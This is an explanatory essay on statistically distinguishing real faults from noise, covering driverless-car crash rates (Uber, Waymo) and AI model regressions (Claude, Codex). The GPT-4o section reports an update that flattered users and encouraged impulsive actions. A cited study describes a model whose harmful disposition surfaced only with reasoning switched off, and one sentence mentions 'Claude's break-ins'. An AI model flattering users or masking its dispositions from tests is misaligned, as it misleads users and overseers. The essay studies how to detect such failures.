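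For counts of rare failures, the comparison becomes very simple. Under the Poisson formula, which assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance of the counts should equal their mean. Suppose a system fails 40 times in 20 weeks, an average of two a week. In 16 of the weeks it fails once, and in the other four it fails six times. The variance is 4, twice the mean. Over *n* weeks, the test statistic is

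*T* = (sum of squared deviations from the mean − total failures) / (mean × √(2*n*))

which gives (80 − 40) / (2 × √40) = 3.16. A correct model would produce a value beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so the constant rate is very doubtful. The four bad weeks probably had something in common. When an analyst applies the same idea to forecast errors that should follow the bell curve, it picks up lopsidedness and heavy tails, and a version for regressions also picks up changing volatility. Heavy tails and changing volatility are the defects that Goldman's losses suggested.

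White's test does not identify which assumption failed, and it is notorious for false alarms with small samples. It also estimates the failure rate from the data without comparing it with the claimed rate, so a system that fails about 20 times a week, with the right amount of variation, passes even if its makers promised two failures a week. Kupiec's test would easily detect that difference. *T* does not depend on the order of the weeks, so it cannot show whether the four bad weeks were consecutive.

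A *posterior predictive check* lets an analyst test whichever part of a model seems most likely to be wrong. The analyst fits the model to the data and uses it to simulate many new data sets of the same size, each time drawing a new value for the unknown rate from the range that the data support. The analyst picks a feature of the real data and counts how often the simulations match or exceed it. For the bank with exceptions on four consecutive days, the natural feature is the longest run. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, only about one simulated year in 10,000 contains a run of four, so the assumption that days are independent looks untenable. If the analyst let a run skip a day, the longest run within any fortnight would also catch exceptions on alternate days, which Christoffersen's test cannot detect.

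The analyst's freedom to choose which feature of the data to check is also the method's weakness. Anyone who tries enough features will find one that looks strange, while checking a feature the model was fitted to will reveal nothing. The check also uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. This makes the simulations resemble the real data more closely than they should, so the check tends to miss problems more often than it raises false alarms.

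A simple check of this kind shows that the best agent's chance of success on the office tasks in CoworkerBench varied from task to task. The agent solved many more tasks on all three runs than its average success rate would predict if every task had the same chance of success. Checking only the average would not have revealed this.

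## Driverless cars: what one death or a few crashes can show

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Anyone who wanted to know whether Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers had one death to judge from, while a bank supervisor has 250 days of results to compare with a risk model.

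We can at least work out how surprising that death would be if the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how much test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is reliable. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) testified to the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, which implies about the same rate.

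Uber's total test mileage is harder to determine. According to the NTSB's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times. The car took about 23 minutes to return to the same stretch of road, so at an average of 25 mph, the fleet drove roughly half a million miles on this route alone. It was one of five routes in Tempe, and Uber tested in four other places. Three million miles is a reasonable working estimate for the total.

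Over three million miles, cars as safe as human drivers would be involved in 0.033 deaths on average. The chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−0.033), or 3.2%. That chance is 1.1% if the true total was one million miles and 5.3% if it was five million.

The 3.2% is the probability of exactly one death in three million miles if Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers, not the probability that they were that safe. It means little until it is compared with the probability of the same record at another death rate. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, that probability would be 24%. The likelihood ratio is then about 7.5, enough to raise a 10% prior probability that the cars were that dangerous to about 45%. Even the rate that fits the record best, one death per three million miles, gives a ratio of only 12.

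Other companies were also testing driverless cars, and the first pedestrian death would have attracted attention whichever company's car was involved. If five companies had each driven three million miles at the human rate, there would have been a 15% chance of at least one death among them. The human rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and drunk drivers, whereas Uber kept its cars in Tempe off highways and at 45 mph or less, with an employee watching.

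### Intervals from a handful of events

A statistician can work out the whole range of rates that the data do not rule out, instead of testing one rival rate at a time. For rare independent failures, the Poisson formula gives the exact 95% interval. Its lower limit is the expected number of events, *m*, at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the value of *m* at which a count no higher than the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a single death, the lower limit solves 1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025, and the upper limit solves e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.025.

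| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by the miles driven shows that one death in three million miles is compatible with a rate of 0.84 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 and a rate 170 times as high are both just inside this range.

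A small number of crashes can still be decisive when the benchmark rate would produce a large number. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied the first 7.14 million miles that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove with no human driver, up to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three in total. The interval for three events is 0.62 to 8.8. At the human benchmark of 2.80 per million miles, there would have been about 20 crashes. So three crashes were enough to show that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, even though the actual rate remained uncertain by a factor of 14.

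When there have been no failures, engineers usually want only an upper limit on the failure rate. The chance of seeing none when *m* are expected is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% at *m* = 3.0. The *rule of three* therefore says that after *n* miles without a failure, the rate is below 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. (The table has 3.7 because it leaves 2.5% above the limit rather than 5%.) Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had completed about 50,000 laps of the route without killing anyone. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate was below one death per 17,000 laps. At ten miles a lap, that limit is about 550 times the human rate.

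The same rule gives Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure, 275 million miles, which is 3.0 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company must drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

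Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. An estimate within 20% of the true value needs about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a Poisson count falls in proportion to the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Someone replying in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a safety engineers' mailing list, asked why there should be only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. This is a fair answer for a company whose cars are already on sale, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before then. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

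### Adding a prior

The interval for Uber uses nothing except one death and three million miles, but people usually know something about a system before it fails. The usual way to include this for a Poisson rate is a *gamma prior*, a distribution with two settings, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. It works as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *b* miles. After *x* further events in *t* miles, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with settings *a* + *x* and *b* + *t*, so the new estimate is

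(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose one analyst thinks Uber's cars are about as safe as human drivers but is unsure, a second thinks the same and is confident, and a third expects the cars to be ten times as dangerous. All rates in the table are deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance driven is three million miles.

| Prior, as an imaginary record | Estimate before | After one death | After no deaths |
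|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 deaths in 46 million miles | 1.09 | 3.07 | 1.02 |
| 5 deaths in 459 million miles | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 deaths in 4.6 million miles | 10.9 | 19.8 | 6.6 |

The death nearly triples the first analyst's estimate and raises the second's by a fifth. The first analyst now gives a 79% probability that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, up from 32%, while the second goes from 44% to 61%. Three million miles is short compared with the imaginary records, so most of their earlier disagreement remains. The first analyst's 95% range is still 0.2 to 9.6, which includes both cars five times safer than human drivers and cars nine times as dangerous.

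### What investigators found in Tempe

The car had recorded what its software did, so the NTSB did not have to rely on counting. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in about 70 feet by braking hard on that road surface.

The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle. At 2.6 seconds it classified her as a bicycle, at 1.5 seconds as an unknown object, and at 1.2 seconds as a bicycle again. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane,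 as a car or a cyclist would.

The software first predicted a collision that it could not steer around when impact was 1.2 seconds away. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, to prevent violent braking after false alarms and to give the employee time to take over. When the pause ended, braking within the limits Uber had set could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

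This sequence stemmed from a design that, in the NTSB's words, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously recognised the person as a pedestrian, and it never recognised this woman as one. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers. This is a plain case of misspecification, because the system's assumptions were wrong about a common event.

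Although one death could not show whether the death rate was one per 100 million miles or a hundred times that, engineers could see from the recording that the same software would probably misjudge the next person who crossed in the same way, and which parts of it to change. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for jaywalking. The simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. That system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the results are consistent with the recording.

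The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip and spent 34% of her driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But Uber's risk model depended on operators paying attention, and Uber had reason to doubt that they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent checks of the in-car video caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017 it had nevertheless gone from two employees per car to one. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

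Chance played a part, since the operator happened to look down just as the woman crossed. But operators looking away and people crossing the road were both common, and Uber had treated them as rarer or less dangerous than they were. Uber could fix its cars without knowing whether they killed more people per mile than human drivers, which is still unknown.

The earlier crash record would not have given useful warning. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. In only two did the test car hit something, once a bent post and once a parked car after the operator had swerved. Judged by these counts, the cars would have looked cautious. Useful warning signs were more likely to be found in recordings of uneventful trips, at any moments when the software had lost track of a jaywalker and nobody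 was hurt.

### Waymo's average and its closed lanes

Eight years later, Waymo has far more data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculation that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo's safety page lists these reductions as 841 and 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply that the cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers, and about three serious ones, compared with 58.

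If we take the human benchmark as exact, the Poisson interval for 185 crashes puts the reduction between 79% and 84%. For the three serious crashes, it is between 85% and 99%. Luck cannot explain differences this large. It could still explain a difference in deaths, because human drivers would be involved in only about three over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance driven would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

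On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department saw a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed, while Waymo spoke of "largely isolated incidents".

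Waymo's own filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, about its first recall for this problem supports the regulator's view. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that one car drove into a closed construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, five did so on April 19, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. If these 13 entries had been independent and equally likely to fall on any of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance of seven or more on one day would be about one in two million. Cars running the same software probably met the same roadworks and made the same mistake.

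Because the mistakes are clustered, the record is closer to three events than to 13 for estimating how often they occur, and an interval based on 13 would be too narrow. But several cars failing on the same day suggests that the failure rate is high when the trigger condition is present. To calculate that rate, an analyst would also need the number of Waymo cars that met closures and handled them correctly, which is not in the filing.

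Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by June 29. It had begun to resume freeway driving on June 25, according to the filing, although Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Between October 1 and November 9, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, again without collisions or injuries, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That makes 13 entries in 38 days before the update and 11 in 40 days after it. The later entries show that the update had not solved the problem, but the two counts do not measure how well it worked, because the fleet had grown, the amount of freeway driving is unknown, and both periods are ones in which something went wrong.

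Waymo announced two further recalls on November 20, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of the month, one of the recalls still had no final remedy, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim response to the closed lanes. This keeps the cars from encountering closed freeway lanes but does not make them less likely to fail if they do encounter one.

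A recall is better evidence of a repeatable fault than a count of incidents. When a company recalls a badly made part, many of the cars may not have the defect. But in the filing about construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 cars had it, because they all ran the affected software. Any of these cars could make a mistake that one of them has made, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers.

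A recall is weaker evidence about the cause. Waymo wrote that its cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The June update addressed both faults, so even if it had worked completely, it would not have shown which one mattered. Both versions of the filing leave the form's separate field for the cause blank. The first version, from June 17, describes the remedy only as software improvements and extra operating procedures.

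Other Waymo recalls also involved software that performed well on average but handled one situation badly. In one of the cases behind NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That recall covers software released from August 20, 2025 until the release of November 5, so an analyst can divide the record at those two dates. The flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

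Such faults are compatible with an 82% reduction. A car that drove into every closed lane it met could still have an excellent average if it seldom met one. The 13 entries in April and May injured nobody, so they did not add to the count of injury crashes. If each had caused an injury, the total would have been about 198 instead of 185, and the reduction 81% instead of 82%. Serious-injury crashes are so rare that a few more would change their average more. Three more in construction zones would have doubled their number, although the reduction would still have been about 90%.

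Breaking the crashes down by type helps a little. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and finds no type in which Waymo's cars were worse by a statistically significant margin. But the crash types do not include faults such as entering a closed lane, and a fault that has not yet caused a crash cannot appear in crash data.

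### Objections to the human benchmark

The reductions also depend on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. Waymo (2026) says that it uses drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. That answers the complaint that a city taxi should not be judged against the national average. But if the company still follows the method it described in early 2026, the comparison covers only surface streets, and the 82% reduction would not be evidence against a ban on freeway driving.

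Some critics say that driverless taxis have fewer injuries partly because they often carry nobody. Waymo replied, in remarks reported by The Verge, that an empty car can still injure people outside it, so empty trips are unlikely to explain a large reduction on their own. Its 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians supports this reply, because a pedestrian is equally exposed whether or not the car has a passenger. Waymo answered a related objection about airbags by saying that they deploy in its cars even when no one is inside, and that it also counts airbag deployments in the other vehicles.

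Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Waymo's whole history amounted to about 0.004% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. The figure is correct, but the precision of a rate depends on the number of events, not on the share of all driving. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The objection matters only for deaths, because the expected number is still tiny.

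A more natural worry is that the company publishing the figures benefits from them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, errors in the data would have to be very large, and all in Waymo's favour, to account for a threefold difference.

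Sataua reports two objections from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. First, Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point for comparison, but thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. No crash count can determine how safe they need to be. Second, Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles counted were driven by versions that no longer exist.

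Waymo's successive reports allow a rough check on whether its cars have become worse. They showed an 82% reduction in injury crashes over the 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, and the same reduction over the 270 million miles to the end of June. If the reduction in the newest 50 million miles had fallen to 60%, the overall figure would have dropped to about 78%. So the cars had probably not become much worse on average by June. But this check would miss a fault confined to one situation and a few software releases, as the school bus fault was.

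## Claude in 2025 and 2026, GPT-4o in 2025: telling a fault from normal variation

Unlike a crash, a slight drop in the quality of a chatbot's answers may give investigators nothing to examine. Even a good chatbot gives some bad answers every day, so a company that receives complaints has to work out whether there are more bad answers than usual. Anthropic faced this problem in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Both times its tests showed nothing wrong at first, but the complaints had real causes.

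| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Some Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 and, until August 28, Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Compiler bug | Almost two weeks from late August 2025 | Some Haiku 3.5 requests |
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
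| Discarded reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limit | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Claude Code in general |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem on the first three faults, all in the infrastructure that runs Claude. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, caused errors while Claude was generating its answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for the chips, and it disrupted the step that shortlists the most probable next words.

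Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The first lowered the default *effort*, which governs how long Claude reasons before answering, from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. The second was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The third added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, instructing Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more.

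Anthropic chose medium effort knowing that its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It accepted this in exchange for speed, but was wrong about what users would prefer.

### Why the complaints looked ordinary

In both years, the faults affected different users at different times and caused different symptoms. In 2026, two of the changes were active together from March 26 to April 7, none was active from April 10 to April 16, and then the third began. A user who never left a session idle would not have encountered the reasoning bug. Anthropic started investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

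A fault in a small share of requests hardly changes the number of complaints. If it affects 1% of requests, and users complain about those three times as often as usual, total complaints rise by 2%. A company that receives 10,000 complaints a week would see swings of about 2% in either direction by chance, and a new release or a popular post can cause much larger ones.

Reading the affected conversations would have helped. But in 2025 Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, according to the postmortem as quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*. The company's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the same passage. A test that scores only the final answer misses an error that Claude later corrects, even though a user may have seen it.

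In 2026 the tests often did not include the conditions that caused the trouble. The reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many of Anthropic's staff were using a different build of the program from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. A test that never creates the trigger condition cannot detect the fault, even if it is run on ten times as many problems. The same limit applies to replay, which investigators later used on Claude's break-ins.

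A test's result can even depend on the model's effort setting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small model trained on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company that tests a model at one setting and releases it at another has therefore not tested the model as its users will experience it.

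### How many problems it takes to see a 3% drop

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation it used a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of this size is hard to detect because benchmark scores have a sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all those that its makers could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

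SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points here, so a 3-point drop would be within normal variation. Related questions increase the error further. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true error was three times the simple estimate.

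Before running a test, an engineer can calculate its *power*, the probability that it will detect a drop of a given size. If each version of the system answers its own set of problems, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives 80% power. Anthropic does not report the scores or the number of problems. If we read the 3% as three percentage points from a score of 80%, and use the 80% variance for both versions, *n* is 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0009, or about 2,800. Using 77% for the second version raises it to about 2,940. With only 500 problems per version, the power is 21%, so the test would miss the drop about four times in five. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original score, the drop is 2.4 points and the requirement is about 4,500 problems.

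Both versions can also answer the same problems, which usually makes the test much cheaper. Some problems are hard for every version, and comparing answers one problem at a time removes that source of variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every problem on which the two versions agree. If *b* is the number that only the old version solves and *c* the number that only the new one solves, the statistic is

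(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and the 5% threshold is 3.84, as in Kupiec's test. Suppose the old version solves 800 of 1,000 problems and the new one 770, with *b* = 65 and *c* = 35. The statistic is 30²/100 = 9, which is strong evidence of a decline. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 1,000 problems, the corresponding statistic would be only 2.7. With this rate of disagreement, 10%, about 860 problems are enough for 80% power.

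A model's answers can change between runs without any fault. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same system on about 25,000 questions with an identical command, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Harmless changes, such as using different chips, raised that share to as much as 2.8%. The overall score moved by at most 0.14 points, and the tests rightly flagged none of these cases. They did flag a drop of 0.3 points in a larger system that stored part of its working memory at lower precision. The evidence for that drop was modest, since two equally good versions would show a drop at least that large about one time in 40.

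Pairing helps less with agents, because their results vary more between runs. The best agent in CoworkerBench had mixed results on 34% of its tasks. If two versions disagree on 30% of problems, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 2,600 problems, almost as many as without pairing. It is then worth repeating each problem and averaging the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons the variation between repeated answers is typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

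A company that finds no regression should therefore also state how large a regression it could have missed, as Kaplan recommends. Suppose two versions get the same score on 500 shared problems but disagree on 10% of them. The 95% interval for the difference extends 2.8 points either way, so a result of "no regressions" would not rule out most of the drop that Anthropic later found.

### A fault in one slice of traffic

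A serious fault can barely change the average success rate if it affects few requests. Suppose the routing error reduced success from 80% to 60% on the requests it affected (these rates are invented). In the worst hour, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points. If it affected 1% of requests, as it might on a quieter day, the overall rate would fall by only 0.2 points, and an unpaired comparison would need about 630,000 requests per version to detect that. Between affected and unaffected requests, however, the difference is 20 points, and about 80 of each would be enough to detect it. A random sample of 8,000 requests would include about 80 affected ones, but finding them would require sorting the sample by server.

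An engineer who compares hardware types, software versions, times of day and kinds of session will find some group that looks bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues offer a *max-drop test* for this, which compares the most extreme drop in any group with the most extreme drops that would appear in simulations where nothing had changed. In their simulations, it was the most powerful test when only one group had deteriorated, while pooling all the groups worked best when the deterioration was general.

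In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. It also improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the request. The team found no single large fault, only smaller ones. One made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all of those sessions had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Engineers could still find the bug because a sudden switch to a language such as Korean is an unusual symptom.

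When a conversation becomes too long, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. The Codex investigation used evaluations to confirm that performance falls each time this happens, and also found that it was happening in a growing share of sessions. Users could therefore have had worse results on average without any change to the system.

### Finding the cause

In 2026, Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude, was unaffected. This ruled out the model and the servers, leaving the software around them as the possible source. The effort change had a known date, and Anthropic reversed it after users said they preferred higher intelligence by default. The reasoning bug took more than a week to discover and confirm, and Anthropic credits users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Anthropic's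 *Model output quality* (2025) also thanked users for detailed reports that helped the company "identify and isolate" the earlier bugs.

Anthropic looked for the harmful line in the system prompt by removing lines and measuring the effect of each removal, a procedure called *ablation*. Unlike testing each change alone before adding it, ablation can find harmful combinations. Suppose two instructions are harmless separately but together lower the score by three points. Testing each alone shows no drop, but removing either one from the finished prompt restores the three points. Something like this may have happened, because Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Ablation fails when either instruction alone is enough to do the damage, because removing one leaves the other in place.

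Ablation also involves many comparisons, any of which may show a drop by chance, and Anthropic does not report how many it made. A fluke is less likely because both Opus models dropped on the same evaluation. In any case, the company did not need to be certain before removing a sentence it could easily put back.

Some faults can be proved without statistics. Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component against a known correct result. Engineers can calculate which words belong on the shortlist affected by the compiler bug and count how many are missing. A log of Claude Code deleting old reasoning twice after one idle period is enough to prove the 2026 bug, since the design allowed only one deletion. Both checks work even if Claude still gives a good answer.

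### Charts for a shift over time

Comparing two versions works when engineers know what changed and when. If they don't, they can run the same test every day and look for a lasting shift. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after a change while keeping false alarms rare. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this kind of monitoring to a statistical tradition dating to E. S. Page's work in 1954.

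Page's *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable on any single day. Suppose a company runs 50 randomly chosen problems a day and normally solves 80%, so it expects 10 failures. It wants to detect a fall to 77%, which would mean 11.5. The chart uses the midpoint, 10.75, as its reference:

sum today = max(0, sum yesterday + failures today − 10.75)

If 12, 9, 13, 11 and 14 failures occur on five successive days, the sum is 1.25, 0, 2.25, 2.5 and 5.75. While the system is unchanged, the sum tends to drift back to zero. After a fall to 77%, the sum rises by an average of 0.75 a day. With the alarm set at 20, false alarms come less than once a year on average, and the chart takes a little over three weeks to detect the fall.

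That would be soon enough to catch a decline like the one from March 4 to April 7, but the length limit lasted only four days. Running 500 problems a day, with the reference and the alarm level adjusted, would reduce the average delay to about four days. A CUSUM chart also helps engineers find the cause, because the day the sum last left zero estimates when the shift began, and they can compare that day with the release log.

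The chart assumes a stable baseline, which is easier to get from a fixed set of test problems than from user ratings, because users change what they ask for. Tibo found, for example, that users were connecting Codex to more and more outside tools. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests that a monitor of real interactions may need to detect changes in what usually follows the preceding interactions, rather than changes in a fixed average.

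### GPT-4o and the wrong measurements

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the evaluations required for release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, so adding more problems to them would probably not have prevented the release.

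The A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the signals OpenAI used to train the system. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings will make the system more agreeable, and users in the test will then rate it well. The good result was therefore not independent evidence that the training had worked as intended.

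Some expert testers had said the system's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers' unease looks justified in hindsight, and OpenAI says it should have listened to them more closely. How much weight their unease deserved depends on how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report. If they object to 60% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Still, OpenAI had no other evidence about the quality that worried them, and a short delay to test for sycophancy would have done little harm.

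*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, from April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, the company explained more fully that it had combined several changes, including a new ratings signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

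The evidence for these causes is weaker than Anthropic's evidence about the length limit. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment in which it retrained the system with one of the changes left out. Restoring the old version shows, at most, that the update as a whole was responsible. The ratings signal is a plausible cause because it would push the system toward the behavior users observed, but OpenAI did not show how much of the sycophancy it caused.

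### What users could tell from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a system has changed without being able to tell why. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent hourly requests to 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. Each request asked for a single word or piece of a word, along with the probabilities the system had assigned. Reading probabilities avoids most of the noise of sampled answers, so small changes can be detected cheaply. The researchers found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. A shift in probabilities doesn't show whether the answers became better or worse. A similar monitor on Anthropic's API in March 2026 should have found nothing, since the changes were in Claude Code.

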